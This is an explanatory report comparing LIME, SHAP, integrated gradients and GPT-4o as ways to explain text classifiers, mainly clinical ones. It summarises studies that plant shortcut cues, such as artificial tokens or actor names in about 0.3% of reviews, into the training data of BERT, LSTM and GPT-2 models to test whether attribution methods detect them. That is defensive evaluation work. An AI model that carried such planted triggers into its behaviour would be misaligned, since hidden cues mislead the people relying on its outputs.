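On long notes, LIME's list of top words can include many that hardly affect the prediction. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a network on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a hospital stay was longer than the median. They used LIME on 20 summaries and deleted the top ten tokens from each, one at a time. The first one or two deletions usually lowered the predicted probability sharply, but after three or four, deleting the remaining six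 or seven changed it little.

Many of the top tokens were underscores, numbers or common words such as "no" and "and". Miok and colleagues call these uninformative, though "no" could matter if it negates a symptom. They also had LIME create 500 altered versions of an invented note. The network gave 86 of these versions, some of them close to nonsense, a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. LIME fits its linear model to such predictions, so its scores partly reflect the network's behavior on text that no doctor would write. Shuffling single columns to measure feature importance in a random forest causes the same problem.

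### SHAP, integrated gradients and GPT-4o compared

*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Lokker et al., 2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and the language model GPT-4o as ways of explaining a network that labels medical research papers as methodologically rigorous or not. The test covered 200 studies with 80,901 tokens and deliberately included many uncertain predictions. GPT-4o chose which tokens to hide, received the network's new predictions, and then scored each token. It was given the tokens themselves in one version and only their positions in the other.

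The study compared the methods by hiding each text's tokens in order of importance and measuring how far the predicted probability moved in the expected direction, averaged over all steps. A higher average means the method was better at finding tokens that affect the network's prediction.

| Method | Average change in probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.202 to 0.247 |
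| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.200 to 0.244 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.029 | 0.014 to 0.043 |
| GPT-4o, with positions only | 0.025 | 0.012 to 0.038 |

SHAP and integrated gradients picked out words about study design, such as "cohort", "pilot" and "blind". GPT-4o performed far worse and cost about a dollar per study. Both of its versions counted "pilot" in favor of rigor, whereas the other methods and the human rating criteria counted it against. The tested model dates from November 2024, and current language models may do much better. But GPT-4o was already given the effect of hiding each token on its own, and an analyst can rank tokens by that effect without a language model.

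SHAP and integrated gradients performed equally well overall, but their scores for the same tokens had a correlation of only 0.367. The choice of method could therefore considerably change a published word list. The network classified research papers, which use fairly standard vocabulary for study design, so the methods may perform differently on clinical notes.

Ranking words also requires choosing how to combine their scores from single notes. Adding up a word's scores over all notes favors common words, while averaging over only the notes that contain it favors rare words with one extreme score. Lokker and colleagues handled this by making separate lists for tokens that occurred at least 1, 10 and 100 times.

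### Whether the methods find planted shortcuts

Clinicians can judge whether the highlighted words are plausible, but not whether the network relied on them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, recommends tests with planted shortcuts because the researchers then know what the network uses.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed an influential version of this test. They added artificial tokens to reviews and online comments, made those tokens determine the label, and trained two older kinds of network on the texts: BERT and an LSTM, which processes words one after another. The networks correctly labeled nearly all new texts containing the planted tokens, while networks trained without the tokens did no better than chance on the same texts. The planted tokens should therefore have received the highest scores.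 The table shows the share that did, with each method in one of its better settings. "Gradient size" is a simpler method that measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each token.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |
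| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Most methods also performed worse when the label depended on two tokens together, as it might with a template phrase. Results also depended on settings. For BERT, changing the blank text that integrated gradients starts from could lower the method's score for a single token from 0.99 to 0.28.

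In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted less obvious cues. They put one actor's name in positive movie reviews and another's in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training set, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Replacing the original actor in positive reviews with the actor planted in negative ones lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. LIME and a new method both distinguished the planted names from random names better than integrated gradients did. The new method traces the network's output back through its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and needs one run of the network per text, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

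A surrogate forest's ranking could easily miss a cue this rare, since shuffling it would change only about 0.6% of the notes. The network might still mislabel many of the notes that contain it. LIME and similar methods avoid this problem if the analyst applies them to notes that contain the name.

Attribution methods such as SHAP may be less useful for detecting when a network relies on the absence of words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports tests on 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. The methods scored features inside a language model instead of words, and the researchers checked whether the features changed by the edit received high scores. SHAP had an AUROC of 0.792 for inserted text but only 0.520, barely better than chance, for removed text. This matters if a network treats the absence of a routine line, such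 as "lungs clear", as a sign of disease. The analyst can test for that by adding the line to notes that lack it, provided that it is true of those patients, and running the network again.
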